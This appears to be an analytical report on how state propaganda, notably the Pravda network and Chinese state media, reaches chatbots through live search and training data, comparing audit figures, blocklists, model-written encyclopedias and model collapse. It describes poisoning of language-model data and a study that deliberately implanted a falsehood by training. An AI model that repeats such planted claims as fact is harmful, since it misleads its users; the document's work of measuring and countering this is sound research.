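Companies add filters and rules to their chatbots that can hide what a model has learned, so the Ukrainian study *What does AI think about Ukraine?* tested open models directly. Li and colleagues studied retrieval by having AI systems search a collection of state-media articles. They found that the answers became less factual and less consistent between languages, especially when the articles came from outlets aimed at foreigners.

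Dates can show whether a chatbot is repeating a claim from memory or from live search, without special access. On 19 July 2026, Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. A model whose training data ended before then can only have got the announcement from a fetched page or from the user.

Citations are a poor guide to whether a chatbot answered from memory or from live search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report from the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites for disinformation, notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without links may still come from the web. Cited pages may also fail to support the answer. NPR cites research in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the pages cited.

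### What the audits counted

In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the full breakdown: 33.5% of answers repeated the false story, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

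Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* turned this into a claim about training. The network's pages are in Common Crawl, but the 33% figure does not separate memory from retrieval, so it can't be used to determine whether any chatbot learned from them. NewsGuard also found a rate of one third in June 2024, when Sadeghi (2024) tested stories from a different network, run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. The rate may therefore depend more on NewsGuard's choice of stories and questions than on the Pravda network itself.

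Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

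They attribute the citations to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that planted ones dominate search results. Three of the questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower questions. One of these asked whether the Pentagon supervised 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia, a detail found only in Pravda's stories.

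Data voids explain these citations well but the false answers less well. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. It could have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or made them up, and the study's design cannot show which. The results also don't rule out deliberate flooding, since a flood of pages would have the most effect where there is the least competition. A state can also create a void by inventing an event that no reporter has any reason to cover.

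GDI deliberately chose such topics. In its October 2026 report, Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large, a French model, did so in 71% of another 128. These figures include answers that repeated a claim and then questioned or rejected it. On Volnoye, Claude attributed the report of its capture to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, while one of Mistral's answers simply said yes.

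*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, Euronews, July 2026) describes a test by the British think tank Demos of material from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, founded this supposed human rights group, which the EU and the United States have sanctioned. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and questioned five models about them in English, French and German.

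Of the models' answers, 16.6% endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, 30.9% discussed the topic without warning users about the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that it had offered the tested model, GPT-4.1 Mini, only to developers and had since retired it.

*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) gives the total as 3,000 answers. Miller, who led the study, also reports that 98% of the foundation's pages set no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take. That is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate chatbots, because any publisher that wants readers has reason to allow crawlers. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* makes a similar objection about intent and criticises the use of leading questions.

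The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, counted citations rather than false statements. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state sources in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, but only two links to the Pravda network.

| Audit | Questions | Sample | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 stories spread by Pravda | Ten chatbots | Repeating the false story | 33% |
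| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, ten of them narrow | 416 answers, four chatbots | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions in five languages | 300 answers, four chatbots | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 answers, five models | Endorsing the material or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
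| NPR | 15 recent stories, two questions each | 180 answers, six chatbots | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 128 answers from each of two models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

### Why the rates are so far apart

Scoring accounts for much of the gap. Of the answers in which Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true in 28%. For Mistral the figure was 48%. As shares of all 128 answers, these become

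Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

These figures are much closer to NewsGuard's 33%, and they show a difference between two models that had looked equally bad. When Claude repeated the claim, it also flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, while Mistral did so 20% of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of a similar failure to distinguish repeating a claim from flagging it. That accusation is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which puts debunked stories in a separate category. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or scoring rules is stronger, because outsiders cannot check the 33% figure without them.

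The wording of the questions also matters. NewsGuard audited Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, in April 2026 and found that it repeated false claims in 50% of English answers, according to Euronews (2026). *Mistral Repeats State-Sponsored Disinformation Half the Time When Prompted* breaks this down by type of question. Le Chat gave false information in one of ten answers to innocent questions, six of ten to leading ones and eight of ten to malign ones, which imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. The 50% is an average that gives each type equal weight. If nine in ten users asked innocently and the rest asked leading questions, the rate would be

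0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

Nobody outside the companies knows the real mix, and ten answers per type give only a rough estimate.

Choice of topic cannot explain the whole gap between the two audits' rates. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard's report, and those questions produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those, the rate would be 13%, well below NewsGuard's. The neutral wording and the instruction to list sources probably lowered the rate, though the two audits also used different sets of chatbots.

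GDI put the Volnoye question to Mistral eight times and got four kinds of answer, from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed. If it asked every question eight times, its 128 answers cover only 16 questions, and a different set of 16 might have given a quite different rate.

GDI's 70% is a fair measure of how often a claim resurfaces when almost nobody has contradicted it. NewsGuard's 33% is better suited to comparing chatbots that faced the same difficult questions, and the 5% is the closest of the three to the rate a neutral questioner would have encountered in April 2025. The Demos figure shows how models handled one group's material. None of these figures measures the share of everyday answers that contain propaganda or what is stored in the models' weights.

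The rates do not show a trend either, since the tests differ so much. NPR's 2026 test also included ordinary search engines. Chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

### Blocking the sources

Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies block Russian state sources or label them clearly. The Insider reports that when Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots in June and August 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok still reproduced material on request, even from the banned outlets RT and Sputnik.

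GDI tested Claude with an exclusion list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 22 percentage points, so the test was too small to rule out a useful effect, but blocking clearly changed the sources much more than the answers.

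Blocking a site does not add a page that contradicts its claims, so the data void remains. Other sites may also carry the same claims. ChatGPT, for example, cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes from a little-known Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. A blocklist that names only sanctioned outlets will miss most of the copies. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counts at least 17 entities under EU sanctions in March 2026, while Euronews puts the Pravda network at 370 sites, 286 of them active that April.

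NewsGuard describes an experiment in which two of its datasets "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims, while leading chatbots gave false answers to one in five of the same questions. NewsGuard sells such data, and success on claims its analysts already know about is weak evidence of success on new ones.

A long blocklist also has drawbacks. Official Russian statements are sometimes the best source for what Russia is claiming, and a chatbot that cannot access them may be unable to explain where a rumour began. Blocking known networks that only repost material is easy and loses little. For other state sources, a warning that every report comes from one government would be more useful than blocking. In NPR's test, ChatGPT gave such a warning about a Taiwanese petition whose reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media.

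Where no reliable pages exist, publishing some would help more than either measure. NPR reports that research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others suggests fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once the fact-checks are in its training data. A fact-check can also help immediately if a chatbot retrieves it.

### Nobody has tested the old stories

No published audit appears to have tested whether chatbots repeat the Soviet account of Katyn, the inflated Dresden death tolls or the claim that Fort Detrick produced AIDS. Audits mostly test for current propaganda. NPR's used stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and *InfoOps Bench* (2026) draws its questions from continuous monitoring of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources.

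For Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), Latvian journalists asked chatbots about the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states, which began in 1940 and which Russian outlets still deny. When asked in Russian, Grok drew on an article from the propaganda site RuBaltic and three from Baltnews, one of which called the occupation a set of myths. Live search can therefore bring back an old Soviet position, but we can't tell from the sources what Grok would have answered without them.

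Tests of models themselves have focused on the war in Ukraine. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models, built on the same base but adapted for different languages, on ten narratives, including denials of the killings at Bucha. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. A model's intended audience therefore does not reliably predict what it will repeat.

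The Institute of the Estonian Language has a larger benchmark that could be extended to older stories. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, it scores 60 models on 75 questions covering 14 propaganda narratives. Claude models ranked highest, but another Claude model graded the answers. Experts from the Estonian group Propastop validated the grader, though a second grader from a different company would make the ranking more convincing.

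The old stories should be easier for chatbots to get right than Volnoye, because historians have written a great deal about them and a search will usually find a refutation. Errors are more likely in details that respectable sources also get wrong, such as the figure of 135,000 dead at Dresden or the codename "Infektion". Researchers could test this by asking chatbots neutral questions about these details in English, German and Russian, first with search off and then with it on, and repeating each question many times. Even 100 correct answers in a row would not rule out an error rate of about 3%.

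## What one model generation passes to the next

Developers replace their models often, so a falsehood in one model's weights matters less if its successor starts without it. A successor trained from scratch doesn't receive the old weights, but it can pick up the same falsehood from text. Its developer may reuse the archived pages the old model was trained on, or the crawl may have collected new pages that older models wrote. The developer may also train it on an older model's output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this practice as a response to the growing demand for training data.

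Testing a finished model rarely shows which of these routes a falsehood took, but the remedy depends on the route. Removing a bad page from the archive doesn't stop an older model from writing the same claim into training examples.

### Chinese state phrases in newer models

The best evidence comes from reused pages. Waight and colleagues looked for traces of Chinese state media in commercial models, using 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, an open training set. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its ending with the real one. They counted the phrase as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters had to change for the endings to match. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases.

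Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the time the paper appeared, the models it tested had essentially been retired. The team therefore repeated the main tests on newer models, as they explain in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority). The ten models in the new memorisation test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed far more of the state phrases than the old ones had.

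Larger models memorise more of everything, so a higher completion rate for state phrases does not by itself show growing state influence. The fairest comparison is with the 1,000 phrases from general Chinese web text that the team also tested. In a hypothetical case, an old model completes 6% of state phrases and 4% of general ones, and a new model completes 30% and 20%. The gap grows from two percentage points to ten, but the ratio stays at 1.5, as one would expect if the new model simply memorised more text of every kind.

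In the original paper, models memorised state phrases at least as often as general ones, and the team reports the same pattern for the newer models. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from newer models memorising better. There is no clear sign that state text has grown relative to the rest of the Chinese web, but it is still in the training data.

Changes to the test may also have raised the scores. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the team's companion site, the new models could write up to 256 tokens, while the old ones could write only 64. The software now searches the whole output for the best match, so a longer output gives it more chances to find one. The new models were also told to continue the text without comment. These changes raise the scores for both state and general phrases, which is another reason to compare state phrases with general ones rather than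 old totals with new ones.

Long phrases reproduced nearly word for word suggest that the models trained on the articles themselves rather than on an older model's output, which would more often reword them. The test can't show whether a developer reused an old snapshot or collected a new one containing the same articles.

The team also repeated a test of political slant for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They asked about 135 questions per country in both English and the national language, and AI judges picked the answer more favourable to the country's leaders and institutions. A separate audit of China added a 38th data point. Across all 38 countries, those with less press freedom tended to get more favourable answers in the national language relative to English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

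The correlation is strong, but it measures how consistently the slant follows press freedom, not how large the slant is. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much their people publish online, which could explain part of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show intent, and the team say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence models in the past.

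The new scores aren't fully comparable with the old ones, or with each other. *Cross-National Audit* excludes any question a model refused to answer, whereas the original study kept refusals in. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Measuring the gap between languages also misses any slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in English as well as Chinese, and a model that praised a government equally in every language would show no gap.

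### A scanning error that reached several models

A single odd phrase is easier to follow than a political slant. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that no state planted. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across a column break and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

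The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, apparently through an unrelated mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it. GPT-3, released in 2020, did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024. The researchers concluded from what is known about the models' training data that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

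A Russian chemist using a pseudonym had already flagged the error in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published papers, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024. Elsevier first defended another paper's use of the phrase, saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and later issued a correction. In April 2025 Google Scholar still listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

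This is good evidence that web text carried one error from GPT-3 into models released four years later. It is weaker evidence that models wrote the phrase into new papers. The phrase did become more common in the 2020s, but most of the papers that an investigator flagged had authors from Iran, and anyone translating from Farsi could make the same mistake again. The test also used text from the source papers, so it shows the models had memorized those papers but not that they would use the phrase unprompted.

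Snoswell and colleagues suggest the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems. Two or three generations of models are too few to show that it is permanent, and a developer who knew about the phrase could probably remove it through training.

### Encyclopedias written by models

Models now write whole encyclopedias that later crawls can collect. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles that its chatbot, Grok, had written or adapted. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of them within three days and compared them with Wikipedia.

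Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice attributing their content to Wikipedia. Some of the others were also copies, but without a notice. The article on an Indian power station, for example, repeated several of Wikipedia's sentences word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". A copied falsehood would remain on Grokipedia after Wikipedia's editors had removed the original.

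Grok used worse sources when it rewrote more freely. Among articles without the notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, against 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Part of the difference is because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources. Blacklisted sites made up about 0.1% of all citations on Grokipedia and 0.04% on Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, and using Wikipedia's own blacklist favors Wikipedia, but independent ratings of the sources gave a similar result.

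Corrections to Grokipedia can also stall. Masnick and Moody's *grokipedia*, a page of posts on the news site Techdirt, quotes a Lawfare investigation that found Grokipedia had stopped processing edits in April 2026. Lawfare submitted an undisputed fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June, and the request stayed "in review", as other users' requests had. Grokipedia had 5.9 million pages by then. Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* reports that updates had resumed by late September, so for about five months readers who found an error had no working way to get it fixed.

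In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million articles from memory, roughly a million of them by GPT-5-mini. They checked a sample of claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's sampled claims and contradicted 1.2%, and they could not verify the remaining 30.5%.

A false rate of 1.2% is low, but it adds up. The researchers extracted up to ten claims per article, so if the rate held throughout, GPT-5-mini's million articles would contain about 120,000 false claims of the kind they checked:

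1,000,000 × 10 × 0.012 = 120,000

The unverifiable claims would number about three million. They are not necessarily false, since Wikipedia may not mention them. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a paper on the project's website, shows an article in which other reliable sites supported five of the six claims that Wikipedia could not settle.

The website publishes the articles as plain HTML at permanent addresses under an open licence, which makes them easy for researchers to inspect and for crawlers to store. Every article carries a warning that a model wrote it, but a filter that keeps only the main text could remove the warning.

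Two of the LLMpedia entries, the versions of *Katyn massacre* written by GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, are a small test of what models have inherited about Katyn. Both name the NKVD as the killers, put the dead at about 22,000 and describe the Soviet denial. Neither presents the Soviet account as fact, although it has been on the web for decades.

Their errors are in the details. GPT-5-mini wrongly includes the International Committee of the Red Cross in the German-led investigation of 1943. DeepSeek lists over 8,000 victims from the Kozelsk camp, 6,000 from Starobelsk and 7,000 from Ostashkov. Shelepin's 1959 memo to the Soviet leadership gave 4,421, 3,820 and 6,311, and counted another 7,305 victims from other camps and prisons. Two English articles can't show how often the models would get Katyn wrong in Russian or in answer to a leading question.

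Chatbots have begun to cite model-written encyclopedias. The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. One of the subjects was Richard Evans, the historian who testified against David Irving. Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics* reports that the model did not cite Grokipedia on HIV and AIDS. Citing it on niche topics but not on HIV and AIDS fits the data-void explanation for citations of the Pravda network.

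AI answers still cite Wikipedia far more often than Grokipedia. Everything-PR News' *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the search-marketing company Ahrefs counted 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia, or about 70 to one. Neither count measures how many of the cited statements were false. A citation in a private chat doesn't reach the next model unless someone publishes the answer or a developer trains on it.

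### How quickly refutations outnumber a false story

Whether a later model finds mostly the false account or mostly the true one depends on how fast people write each. Take an invented example that starts with 1,000 pages stating a planted story as fact. Each year, people add 200 pages that refute it and 20 that repeat it, and no page disappears. After t years, the false share is

(1,000 + 20t) / (1,000 + 220t)

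The false account's share is then 52% (1,100 of 2,100 pages) after five years and 37.5% (1,200 of 3,200) after ten. Although refutations outnumber new repetitions ten to one, the old pages keep the false account in the majority until the sixth year. The decline then slows, and the share would take 33 years to reach 20% and 450 years to reach 10%.

A filter that removes 80% of the false pages and none of the refutations greatly lowers the false share, to 18% after five years (220 false pages and 1,000 refutations). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

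| What changes in the example | False share after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 37.5% |
| A filter removes 80% of false pages | 18% | 11% |
| A filter removes 80% of all pages on the subject | 52% | 37.5% |
| People stop writing refutations after year 5 | 52% | 55% |
| Nobody ever writes a refutation | 100% | 100% |
| The developer combines every yearly snapshot and keeps duplicates | 64% | 50% |
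| Models add 300 pages a year, in the same proportions as the existing pages | 64% | 53% |
| Models add 300 pages a year, 90% of them correct | 35% | 24% |

A story that nobody refutes is the worst case. The same filter would cut the 1,100 pages about it to 220 after five years, but all 220 would still be false. A model trained on them might learn the story less well, yet nothing in its training text would contradict it. Many planted stories about minor incidents may go unrefuted, because historians and fact-checkers tend to check claims that are already well known.

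If people lose interest and stop refuting a planted story after five years while others keep repeating it, the share of accounts that are false starts to rise again. This could happen to a Cold War story once the historians who exposed it have retired.

Pages written by models can slow or speed the decline in the share of pages that repeat a planted story. If models copy the existing mix of accounts, they slow the decline, because each year's new pages reflect the previous year's web. If they get the story right nine times out of ten, they speed it up. The two LLMpedia entries got the main question about Katyn right. The accuracy of today's models on a planted story therefore affects how often it appears in the training data of later models.

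Models learn some claims more easily than others, so the share of pages is not the same as the chance that a model will give a false answer. In the example, every page is also equally likely to reach the training set, but one widely copied encyclopedia article could outweigh dozens of obscure pages.

### Training on an older model's output

Researchers studying models trained on model-written text have mostly asked whether those models get worse overall. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) traces the idea of model collapse to Shumailov and colleagues. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), they trained each model on the output of the one before and found that quality declined over the generations, with rare material disappearing first.

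Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 1,000 pages for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the successor trains on nothing else, it can't recover what is missing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that developers don't normally throw away their human text. In *Is model collapse inevitable?* they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it, and errors stopped growing. Later studies differ on how well this prevents collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one in which the error levelled off even when each model trained on only a sample of the accumulated text. It also cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted when human and model text were mixed. Others argue that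 accumulation only delays collapse.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from definitions. A model can stay slightly worse than one trained only on human text without getting worse in every generation, and researchers may or may not call that collapse. The mix of human and model-written text also matters. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests a case closer to the real web, in which both kinds of text accumulate but the human share keeps falling, and counts the training rounds before a model's performance drops below a set level. The 2026 review of countermeasures concludes that collapse is inevitable with model-written text alone and that a high enough share of human text is critical for avoiding it.

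### One false claim and overall quality

None of these results shows whether a particular falsehood will survive, because a model can still repeat the planted story after improving on average, or forget it as overall quality declines. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that fluency and factual accuracy diverge when language models train repeatedly on model output, so fluent prose is not evidence that the facts have survived.

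The sampling argument also applies to a single claim. Suppose each generation trains only on its predecessor's pages and, apart from chance variation, repeats the true and false versions of a story in the proportions it found. The false share stays the same on average, but chance moves it up or down in each generation, and once a version disappears, it never returns. A false version that begins on 30% of the pages has a 30% chance of eventually becoming the only version.

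How long it takes for one version to disappear by chance depends on how much each model writes about the subject. It takes about 12 generations on average with ten pages per generation, and about 1,200 with 1,000 pages. Chance alone is therefore a danger mainly for obscure subjects, where the refutation is as likely to disappear as the lie.

Keeping the human text stops this loss and protects a model's general quality, but it preserves both the accurate and the planted versions, including every archived page that blames Germany for Katyn. A developer who follows the advice on avoiding collapse still has to deal with planted pages separately.

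Real models don't copy proportions so faithfully. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that models can replicate errors in their training text after pretraining, and that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A finished chatbot's answers may therefore contain fewer well-known falsehoods, such as the story that Fort Detrick produced AIDS, than the web pages it learned from. Training on those answers could make the next model more accurate on such subjects. Post-training is less effective against falsehoods its designers don't know about.

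Older models also add their own errors. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) used an AI judge to check 40 answers from a training set written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The judge found a clearly false claim in 11 of them. Typical errors were invented minimum scores and invented statistics attributed to real organisations. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 43%, and nobody checked the judge's individual verdicts. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old and fairly weak model, so newer ones may do much better.

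Slocum and colleagues showed that direct training can implant a specific falsehood in a model, though they did so deliberately. No study has yet traced a historical falsehood from a model that learned it from the web, through that model's ordinary output, into a successor. Researchers could test this with open models by training two successors on the same older model's answers, one on the full set and the other on the set without any answers that endorse the claim.
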